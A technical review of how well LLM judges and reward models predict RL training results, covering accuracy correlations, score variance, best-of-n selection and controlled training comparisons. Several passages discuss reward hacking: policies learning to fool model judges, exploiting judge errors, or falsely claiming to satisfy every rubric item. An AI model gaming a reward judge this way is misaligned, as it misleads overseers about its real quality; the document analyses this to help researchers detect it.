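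The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how well accuracy predicts training results. The researchers compared more than 70 combinations of metric and prompt category, and with nine judges an irrelevant metric has about a 1 in 40 chance of a correlation above 0.67. Accuracy did well across categories, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. The benchmark's human preferences, the final votes and most of the training prompts also came from Chatbot Arena. A judge that had learned the tastes of Arena users would do well on both measures, but its accuracy might predict much less about other ratings, such as clinicians' ratings of medical answers.

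Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, came closer to assigning accuracy. They trained ten judges from the same base model, Llama-3-instruct-8B, and randomly flipped a different share of the preference labels for each one. The judges therefore differed in accuracy because of noise that the researchers had added, and the base model could not be a confounder. One judge at a time played the "golden" judge, whose scores counted as the truth, while the other nine served as imperfect proxies. This gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the outcome was the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered:

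$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J^*$ is the average golden score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained with the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained with the golden judge.

Accuracy correlated with this outcome at 0.75 for best-of-n selection and at 0.64 for training with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variance. The 90 pairs behind it also provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would, because they reuse the same ten judges and their ten PPO policies. Measuring accuracy on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67.

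Even if accuracy were the only thing that mattered, a moderately accurate judge would waste much of the policy's effort. Wen and colleagues consider a judge whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. In this model, one extra point of judge score brings on average

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2} = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

points of true reward, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the true reward, $\sigma^2$ that of the noise, and a the judge's accuracy on pairs. At 90% accuracy, d is about 0.90. At 75% it is 0.5, so half of any improvement in the judge's score is an illusion. But d never becomes negative, which means that this kind of noise slows progress without reversing it. In some of the best-of-n tests the golden score fell as selection became stronger, so the judges' errors can't have been independent noise. Some answers must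 have appealed to the proxy for reasons that the golden judge did not share, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't reveal how many such answers a policy could find.

### Nine good judges with the same result

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

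They count nine of these judges as both strong and well matched to the policy. All nine started from a Tulu model and were trained at least partly on the Tulu preference data, whose prompts also appeared in PPO training.

| Judge's base model | Judge's preference data | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 60.4 |
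| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 64.9 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 |

Among the top eight, benchmark scores run from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies' results run only from 59.5 to 60.7. With deviations measured from the two averages, the products sum to −3.02 and the squares to 150.9 and 1.20, so the correlation is

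$$r = \frac{-3.02}{\sqrt{150.9 \times 1.20}} \approx -0.22$$

Including the ninth judge changes the correlation to −0.26. Dropping the judge that scored 55.5 from the top eight changes it to +0.22. Because removing one judge reverses its sign, the correlation is not evidence that accuracy harms or helps training.

Noise could account for most of the differences between these policies. Two of the judges have the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two-thirds as large as the range across all the policies. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from several PPO settings, which helps any judge whose policy peaks early and then gets worse. Training the policy directly on the Tulu preference data with DPO had given 60.3, so the recipe may have a ceiling that the policy reaches with any decent judge.

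Accuracy does matter at the bottom of the benchmark's scale, and the evidence for this is close to experimental. Malik and colleagues trained three more judges on data with flipped labels. One has the same listed settings as the judge that scored 55.5, but the flipped labels lowered its benchmark score to 41.4 and its policy's result from 60.7 to 56.4. Another scored 6.1, far below chance, and its policy fell to 38.0, 16 points worse than before training. A team can therefore use a benchmark to reject a broken judge, even if it can't use one to choose among several good judges.

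### When accurate judges train worse policies

The remaining five judges are less well matched to the policy. Three start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and two start from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training. The correlation between benchmark score and training result depends heavily on which of these groups an analyst includes.

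| Judges included | Number | Benchmark scores | Policies after PPO | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | −0.26 |
| The same, plus three with flipped labels | 12 | 6.1–68.5 | 38.0–60.7 | +0.88 |
| All judges | 17 | 6.1–72.6 | 38.0–60.7 | +0.72 |
| All except the three with flipped labels | 14 | 49.8–72.6 | 54.5–60.7 | −0.72 |

Most of the pooled correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and training result comes from the judge that scored 6.1 on the benchmark. Without the three deliberately damaged judges, the correlation is −0.72. Among the other 14, the judge with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, had the worst training result, with its policy improving only from 54.1 to 54.5.

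A judge's lineage confounds the relationship between its benchmark score and the training result. Llama-based judges score higher on the benchmark but train this policy worse, so higher scores would be associated with worse policies even if accuracy did no harm. Across the 14 judges, a benchmark score 10 points higher is associated with a training result 2.2 points lower. Among the nine well-matched judges, the difference is less than 0.2 points.

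Some of the judges apparently differ only in lineage, which allows a fairer comparison. Among those trained on the Tulu data with identical settings, the Llama-based judge scored 69.5 on the benchmark and its policy scored 56.4. The two Tulu-based judges scored 60.0 and 58.9, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Among judges trained on both datasets, the policies of two Llama-based judges scored 54.5 and 55.8, while the policy of their Tulu-based counterpart scored 60.4. The gap in policy scores between lineages, roughly 3 to 6 points, is well above the differences between judges with the same lineage and recipe. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty on drift from the starting policy.

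They conclude that a judge should share the policy's lineage, but the data show only that Llama-based judges trained this Tulu policy poorly. To tell whether the cause was the mismatch or a general weakness of Llama-based judges in PPO, someone would have to train a Llama policy with both kinds of judge and see whether the ranking reverses. Lineage is also a matter of degree, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training.

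The cause of the gap is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer answers from their own base model, but that preference alone can't explain the gap, because every answer during training comes from the policy and gets the same bonus. The judge has to distinguish between the policy's answers, and a benchmark with answers from 20 models may not test this well.

The Llama-based judges did, however, outperform the other 14 judges at picking the best of 16 answers from the same Tulu model. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results was 0.87. Four other sets of benchmark scores correlate with RewardBench 2 at 0.89 to 0.97 across the 17 judges, so switching benchmarks would hardly have changed the predictions for training.

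### The spread of scores under the current policy

Noam Razin and colleagues offered a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which Malik and colleagues cite. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a judge places answers. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are, because a policy learns little from answers that all earn nearly the same reward. The relevant quantity is the variance of the judge's scores across answers that the current policy π writes to a prompt x:

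$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of those answers. Razin and colleagues prove that if this variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat around the current policy. Even a perfectly accurate judge can then take extremely long to improve it, and a less accurate judge with more widely spread scores can do better in the same time.

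Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a medical question, each a third of the time. Correct answers are worth 1 to the patient, incomplete ones 0.5 and wrong ones 0.

| Answer | True value | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Incomplete | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Judge A orders all three pairs correctly. Judge B prefers the wrong answer to the incomplete one, so its accuracy is only 67%. But the variance of A's scores is about 0.00007, and that of B's is about 0.127. If the policy has one adjustable weight per answer and takes a small step along the gradient of the expected score, the true value rises in proportion to

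$$\sum_i p_i^2 (r_i - \bar r)(q_i - \bar q)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer i, $r_i$ its score and $q_i$ its true value. The sum is 0.0011 for judge A and 0.039 for judge B. The less accurate judge improves the policy 35 times as fast.

More training would not fully help judge A if the algorithm also penalizes drift from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of weight β, the best attainable policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. At β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main runs, that policy would answer correctly 40% of the time with judge A and almost always with judge B.

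Multiplying A's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example without changing A's accuracy. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation of each group, and with that division judge A would improve the policy about 25% faster than B. But rescaling also magnifies errors. If A's scores for the same answer vary by 0.02 between readings, the noise is larger than the differences between the answers, and no multiplication can separate the two.

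The variance of a judge's scores affects how fast a policy changes, but the judge also has to move the policy in the right direction. The judge that only counts spelling mistakes could have high variance, so high variance alone doesn't make a judge good.

Because the variance is taken over the policy's own answers, the same judge can train one policy well and another poorly. It may give a weak model's answers clearly different scores but give almost all of a stronger model's answers the same score. This could explain the lineage effect, if the Llama-based judges gave Tulu's answers very similar scores, but Malik and colleagues do not report the variances needed to check. A team can measure the variance for its own policy before training by sampling several answers per prompt and scoring them with the judge.

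### Grading the judge's reasons

Another response is to look for a better static measure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Such a judge can choose correctly for a bad reason. For example, it may prefer a sympathetic reply because of the reply's bullet points, and a policy trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points. The paper therefore computes a fidelity score, the share of test pairs on which the judge picks the right answer and gives reasons that match a reference explanation. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human reviews for one of the three benchmarks, and also decided whether the reasons matched. It agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 53 cases.

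The motivating example compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. A Qwen3-8B policy improved when it trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when it trained with RRM-32B. The judges' fidelity scores were 44.5% and 30.6%, respectively. Fidelity had a correlation of 0.947 with the policies' average results on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.366 for accuracy.

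These correlations appear to come from seven judges: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two fine-tuned versions of each, and RRM-32B. With so few data points, the 95% intervals are about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy, so they overlap. The contrast also depends mostly on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. RRM-32B is the only judge not based on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and the policy was a Qwen3-8B model. The collapse may therefore have been caused by poor reasoning or by a mismatch like the one in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

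The correlations depend just as much on which benchmarks measure the policies. The policies' averages cover eight benchmarks, and the largest gains came on WildBench and Arena-Hard-v2, where another model judges the answers. Without these two, the correlations across the six judges fall to about 0.40 for fidelity and 0.45 for accuracy. Fidelity may therefore predict a policy's scores from a model judge better than it predicts other abilities. The study of reasoning judges described earlier also found policies that had learned to fool Arena-Hard.

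Lai and colleagues have stronger evidence from judges they trained themselves. They started with two copies of the same model and rewarded one for any correct verdict and the other only when both its verdict and its reasons were correct. All other training settings were the same.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
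| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

At both sizes, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, but the policy improved by more than 2 points. This supports the claim that something other than accuracy made these judges better for training. It doesn't show that sound reasoning was the cause, because the judges rewarded for their reasons had also learned from a stronger model's explanations. The table gives one result per judge, with no spread across seeds, and the improvements shrink to 0.9 and 1.7 points without WildBench and Arena-Hard-v2.

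The 8B judge rewarded for verdicts alone is another case against relying on accuracy to predict training results. That training raised its accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy it then trained averaged 57.6, half a point below the one trained with the original judge.

### Judges of phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer link between static accuracy and usefulness. The paper's benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on Android phones, such as changing a setting in an app. Human annotators marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers combined six judging methods with five language models to make 30 judges, then tested whether the more accurate judges also ranked the agents more accurately.

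Across the 30 variants, the quality of the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with accuracy and 0.90 with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The correlation with precision, the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that were right, was zero.

The 0.90 correlation is weak evidence about training, because no agent learned from the judges in this test. The same human labels were used to measure both a judge's accuracy and how well it ranked the agents, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed. A judge with no errors would by definition have ranked the agents perfectly. The 30 variants are also not independent, since each method appears five times and each language model six times, though the result held when Wang and colleagues left out single methods or models.

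The finding about precision is particularly risky to apply to training. When a judge ranks agents, wrongly accepted failures barely affect the ranking if they are spread evenly, because they raise every agent's success rate by a similar amount. During training, each wrongly accepted failure rewards the policy for a failed attempt, and the policy may learn to fail in the ways the judge accepts. A team choosing a judge to provide rewards might therefore care more about precision than a team ranking finished agents would.

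Wang and colleagues also used judges as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter phone agent, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, with GRPO on the easy tasks of AndroidWorld. They report that judges with better benchmark results led to better agents. AndroidWorld can check the state of the phone with a program, so researchers can measure whether the agent improved without asking a second model. But the correlation of 0.90 across 30 variants comes from the ranking test, so it is not evidence of how well the benchmark predicts training results.

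## Selecting outputs with the judge

A team can measure a judge's effect without training anything. The policy writes several answers to each question, the team keeps those answers fixed, and the judge picks one per question. The outcome evaluator then scores every answer. Over m questions, the judge's gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m}\big(Y_{x,\text{pick}} - \bar Y_x\big)$$

where $Y_{x,\text{pick}}$ is the outcome of the judge's pick for question x. $\bar Y_x$ is the average outcome of all the answers to that question, which is what a random pick would achieve on average. This is interventional evidence, because the two conditions differ only in how the answer is chosen.

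Both terms come from the same question, so a hard question lowers both and its difficulty cancels out. For the judge in the medical log described earlier, the gain would be exactly zero. The policy's capability also cancels out, as long as one policy wrote all the answers. If several models wrote them, the judge can produce a gain by recognizing the strongest model's style, but the team could have gotten much of that gain by always using the strongest model.

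The result also depends on which answers are in the set. When choosing among four ordinary answers, Landesberg's GPT-5 judge captured 21.0% of the gain a perfect selector would have achieved. The figure rose to 67.2% when the set included answers from a model told to be unhelpful, which almost any judge can reject.

A judge can beat a random pick and still do worse than a method that needs no judge. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten judges sets of ten answers to problems in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each set contained nine random samples and one greedy answer, which the policy writes by always taking the most likely next token. On a scale where the greedy answer scores 0 and the best answer in the set scores 1, a random pick averaged −0.193 and the best judge averaged 0.177. All ten judges beat the random pick, but four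 did worse than the greedy answer, which requires only one sample and no judge. Sampling more randomly can also inflate a judge's gain over a random pick, because it adds bad answers that lower the random pick's average but that the judge can avoid.

### How large the gain should be

Suppose the outcomes of a policy's answers to one question have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the judge's scores have mean m and standard deviation s. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected outcome of an answer with score S is

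$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = \mu + \rho\sigma\,\frac{S - m}{s}$$

The judge picks the highest of n scores. On average, that score lies $M_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $M_n$ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. The choice depends only on the scores, so the equation also holds for the answer that the judge picks. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

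$$G_n = \rho\,\sigma\,M_n$$

| Answers per question (n) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_n$ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.87 | 2.16 |

Going from 4 answers to 40 takes ten times as much computation but only about doubles the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that $M_n$ approaches $\sqrt{2\log n}$ from below as n grows. This approximation is poor for small n. For four answers it gives 1.67, but the actual value is 1.03.

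A perfect judge has a correlation of 1 and gains $\sigma M_n$. The share of the possible gain that a judge captures, which Landesberg calls recovery, should then equal ρ for any n. Landesberg's test of five judges on the same 500 prompts, with four answers per prompt, provides a check.

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
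| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The formula is never off by more than six percentage points, except in Landesberg's test with four answers from a single model, where the correlation was 0.29 but recovery was only 2.2%. That test had only 24 prompts, so the result may be due to chance, but tied scores are another likely cause, since 69% of the pairs were tied.

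Ties matter because a judge that only separates bad answers from good ones can correlate highly with outcomes and still miss the best answer. Suppose four answers are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the judge gives the first three 0.85 and the last 0.2. Scores and outcomes correlate at 0.96, but selection by score is a random pick among the first three. That pick averages 0.8, which is 60% of the possible gain over the 0.65 average of a random pick from all four.

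Asking the judge to compare answers directly removes most ties but doesn't always improve recovery. In Landesberg's tests with two answers per prompt, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers and GPT-4.1-mini comparing every pair, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3%. Recalibrating the scores, as Causal Judge Evaluation does, cannot help if it uses only the score, because the order of the answers stays the same.

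### Forty answers to each question

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 medical and 200 science questions. Two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote up to 40 answers to each question. Two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-OSS-120B then graded the answers each judge scored highest. These top-scoring answers beat a single ordinary answer in all 32 combinations of policy, judge, subject and number of answers. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40. The average answer in the sets was about as good as the single answer, so the gains over a random pick are about the same.

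The gain at 4 answers is enough to predict the gain at 40, because ρ and σ stay the same:

$$7.8 \times \frac{2.16}{1.03} \approx 16.4$$

The observed 17.2 is close to this, and the judges showed no sign of losing the ability to make useful distinctions by the fortieth answer. The check covers only how the gain grows with n, so it can't separate ρ from σ, whose product is about 7.6 points. That product could come from a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 15 points, or from a better judge and more uniform answers.

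The experiment doesn't show whether patients would notice the improvement, because the judge and the grader used the same rubric. The judge's prompt contained the full rubric for the question, and GPT-OSS-120B then graded the chosen answer on each item of that rubric. The experiment therefore shows that a judge given a rubric can find answers that a larger model scores higher on the same rubric. Any fault in the rubric affects both the choice and the grade, so in the sodium bicarbonate example the judge could pick the dangerous reply over the safe one without lowering the grade.

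Users' questions also don't come with a rubric, and a judge without one would probably correlate less with the outcome. The team could test this by hiding half of the rubric items from the judge and grading only on the hidden items. Having clinicians grade without the rubric would be a stronger test. GPT-OSS-20B is also from the same model family as the grader, but that can't explain the whole result, because the Qwen judge's picks beat the single answer in all of its settings too.

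The formula is less reliable for much larger sets. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected outcome of the judge's pick as

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

where Q(u) is the average outcome of answers at quantile u of the judge's scores. With 40 answers, half of all picks come from the top 1.7% of scores, so errors there matter far more than errors elsewhere. If the judge's errors are normal and independent of quality, more answers always help. With Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, the gain levels off. With still heavier tails it eventually falls back to zero, because an extremely high score then reflects a large error more than a good answer. If the errors are largest for bad answers, even normal errors can push the result below a random pick.

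Gui and colleagues observed such a reversal with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When a Tulu reward model scored the answers without the question, accuracy was highest with 4 answers and 6.0 percentage points lower with 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). With the question included, none of the four reward models they tested showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy. Reversals were also rare on the other tasks they tested, and the few that occurred were all in code generation. With a set of 40 answers, a team can calculate the gain for any smaller number but can't rule out a reversal at 400.

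### Checkpoints and preference pairs

Teams also use judges to choose between checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training. Each checkpoint answers the same questions, and the team keeps the one with the highest average score. Random errors average out over many questions, so a judge that ranks single answers poorly may still choose checkpoints well, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If the judge also supplied the training rewards, later checkpoints may score higher because they have learned to produce answers it overrates.

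The fixed-candidate experiment also works for choosing a checkpoint, with the average outcome of all the checkpoints as the baseline, but it needs more data. In best-of-n selection, each question tests the judge separately, so 200 questions give 200 tests. A training run gives only one choice of checkpoint, so the team would have to repeat that choice over many runs to estimate the gain.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest outcome-evaluator score also biases that score upward. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Zhang and colleagues' results for a 7-billion-parameter policy are the highest scores across validation checkpoints, so they are subject to this bias. A team can avoid it by measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new questions.

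Judges can also select the training data. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, built a 32-billion-parameter judge called RISE and compared it with GPT-4o at selecting data. An internal policy generated 16 answers per prompt, and the judge compared them in an elimination tournament. The two best and two worst answers formed pairs for DPO training. If the tournament found exactly those four, then under the normal model the preferred answers would be better than the rejected ones by about 3.05ρσ on average, compared with zero for random pairs.

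| Policy | AlignBench average | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| After DPO with GPT-4o's pairs | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| After DPO with RISE's pairs | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

GPT-4o graded the answers on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of chat models. If GPT-4o preferred answers like those it had chosen as a judge, that would have favoured the policy trained on its pairs, so such a bias can't explain RISE's lead. But RISE was trained partly on judgments written by GPT-4o, so the two may share some preferences that people don't.

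The size of the lead is doubtful. Yu and colleagues describe the results as having two parts, language and reasoning, yet every average in the table is lower than both of its parts. Either the table contains an error or the average includes something besides these two parts. The lead is 0.20 points by the reported averages and less than 0.07 by the mean of the two parts. With one result per judge, even the larger figure could be run-to-run noise. The comparison also lacked a policy trained on random pairs, so the gains over the original policy don't show how much the judges' choices contributed.

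### From selection to training

The RISE comparison measured the policy after training, but most selection experiments measure only the chosen answer. Their results apply to answers that the policy already writes with some regularity. Unlike training, best-of-n can only return an answer that appears among the n samples, so if the policy writes a kind of answer with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability at most np.

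Suppose a policy writes one answer in 100,000 that wrongly earns full marks, perhaps by asserting that it meets every rubric item. An experiment with 40 answers to each of 200 questions has about an 8% chance of including at least one such answer among its 8,000. In deployment, best-of-40 would show one to at most one user in 2,500. Zhang and colleagues' training set of medical questions has about 17,000 prompts, so one pass of GRPO with eight answers per prompt produces about 136,000 answers and has about a 74% chance of including at least one such answer. If it outscores seven answers that tie with each other, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and after enough updates the policy could be writing such answers all the time.

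A judge's usefulness can depend on how it is used, even when the policy's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues also used their judges for beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers and the policy continues from the best ones. Beam search helped in most settings, but with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on science questions fell from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 51.0, although best-of-n selection with the same judge had helped. The 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge was among the best selectors in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but when the policies used its critiques to revise their answers, the results were about 5% worse than the better of selection and the greedy answer. The Llama-based judges in the RewardBench 2 experiments showed a similar mismatch between selection and training.

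A judge may also be useful for training even if it adds little when selecting outputs. A judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.1 captures only about a tenth of the possible gain from selection, because each pick relies on a few noisy scores. Training combines scores from thousands of prompts, so independent errors partly cancel and the policy may still improve steadily. Landesberg trained no policies and presents the implications for reinforcement learning only as an analogy. A small selection gain is a weak reason to reject a judge for training, provided the gain is clearly above zero.

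## Training runs that differ only in the judge

Best-of-n selection shows how well a judge chooses among answers that a policy already writes. To find out what training with a judge does, a team has to train the policy, and to credit the result to that judge it has to train a second copy with a different one. Suppose the medical team's current judge marks each rubric item true or false, and the team wants to know whether rating each item from 0 to 10 would produce a better policy. A controlled experiment would go like this:

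1. Copy the starting weights, so that both arms begin with the same policy.
2. Give both arms the same training prompts and rubrics in the same order, and sample the same number of answers per prompt.
3. Use the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and penalty on drift.
4. Decide before training how many updates each arm gets and which checkpoint to test.
5. Score the answers with true/false verdicts in one arm and with ratings in the other.
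6. Test both policies on the same new prompts, with the same settings and the same outcome evaluator.
7. Repeat both arms with several seeds.

If the average outcomes then differ by more than run-to-run noise can explain, the judge caused the difference.

Even if the team keeps all other settings equal, the two runs will produce different answers. The policies differ slightly after the first update, so the judges then score different texts, and the policies move further apart. This divergence is part of the judge's effect. Making both judges score one arm's answers would remove the feedback that leads a policy toward answers its own judge overrates.

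The way policies are tested can affect their measured scores more than the judge does. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when both always took the most likely next token, but 23.6 points lower when both had their reasoning mode switched on.

A shared stopping rule can also lead to different amounts of training. If each run stops when its judge's average score levels off, runs whose scores climb slowly train for longer. Training every run for the same number of updates avoids this.

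### Tuning, checkpoints and distance

Using the same settings for both judges may favor one of them. The team probably chose its learning rate while using the true/false judge, which puts the new judge at a disadvantage. Trying several settings for the new judge and keeping the best result creates the opposite bias, because part of that result's lead is luck. If the team tries eight learning rates that all work equally well, and the seed alone gives the results a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 7 points too high on average, which is more than many real improvements.

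To prevent this, the team can try the same number of settings for each judge, rerun the winning settings with new seeds, and compare the judges on those reruns alone. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method, keeping the training configuration fixed for all versions of a judge. No version got extra tuning, but the results only show which version worked best with those settings.

Choosing each arm's checkpoint by its own judge's score is risky because the score may rise or hold steady while the policy gets worse. Verma trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool, and its reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. When two judges are compared, choosing checkpoints this way mainly hurts the arm whose judge is easier to fool, since it tends to pick the checkpoint that fools that judge best. The test would be fair only if the team also planned to choose its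 final model this way.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test results inflates the scores, as described earlier, and can also distort a comparison between methods, because the inflation is largest for methods whose results fluctuate most from checkpoint to checkpoint. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right element of a screenshot, and they report each method's results at the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks. The inflation probably didn't decide their main comparison, because reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint beat reinforcement learning from a late one at every step they tested.

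Small test sets make the problem worse. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. The 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and about 4 points with 500, so the "best" checkpoint on a small set may just have drawn easy questions. The simplest solution is to always test the last checkpoint. If the policies tend to get worse late in training, the team can choose checkpoints on validation questions and test them on new ones.

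The team also has to decide at what point to compare the arms. Two policies with the same number of updates may have moved very different distances from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy writes more answers that $\pi_0$ would rarely have written.

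Suppose that with either judge, a policy at distance $d$ from the starting policy is $4d - d^2$ points better. The policy improves at first and gets worse once it exploits the judge's errors. Judge B's scores are more spread out, so the policy trained on them moves twice as fast.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| After 200 updates | distance 1, gain 3 points | distance 2, gain 4 points |
| After 400 updates | distance 2, gain 4 points | distance 4, gain 0 points |

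The policy trained with judge B scores 1 point higher than the other policy after 200 updates and 4 points lower after 400, but the two always tie at equal distance. The comparison at equal updates matters to a team with a fixed computing budget. Comparing at equal distance shows whether one judge pushes the policy in a better direction. But the judge also determines how fast the policy moves, so matching the distances removes part of the judge's effect. Testing several checkpoints from each run and recording both updates and distance allows both comparisons, but it requires more testing.

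The team should choose which comparison to use before it sees the results. Verma compared ways of stabilizing training, and either of two methods could have been called the winner: one had the best validation accuracy at step 40 but never completed the 100 steps, while another reached the highest reward within 100 steps.

### Three features of a judge's prompt

Zhang and colleagues ran controlled experiments on three features of a judge's prompt. Their reference judge looks at one rubric item per call, writes a critique, and then gives a true/false verdict. They changed one feature at a time:

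- **Verdict format:** the judge rates each item from 0 to 10.
- **Critique:** the judge gives its verdict before the critique, or writes no critique.
- **Batching:** the judge assesses all the rubric items in a single call.

They trained both small policies with every version on medical or scientific questions, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Two policies, two judges and two subjects make eight trained comparisons per change. They tested each medical policy on HealthBench and 500 held-out questions from RaR-Medicine. They tested each science policy on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions from 75 fields, and 500 held-out questions from RaR-Science. This gives 16 scores per change, each an average over repeated runs.

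The table shows the change from the reference judge, averaged over each policy's two tests. One point is 0.01 on the rubric score.

| Policy, judge and subject | Ratings | Verdict first | No critique | Batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen judge, medicine | −0.60 | +1.10 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen judge, science | +3.00 | +4.35 | +3.25 | −1.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS judge, medicine | +0.55 | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.65 |
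| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS judge, science | +1.70 | −0.85 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen judge, medicine | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen judge, science | −0.70 | +1.30 | −0.25 | −1.65 |
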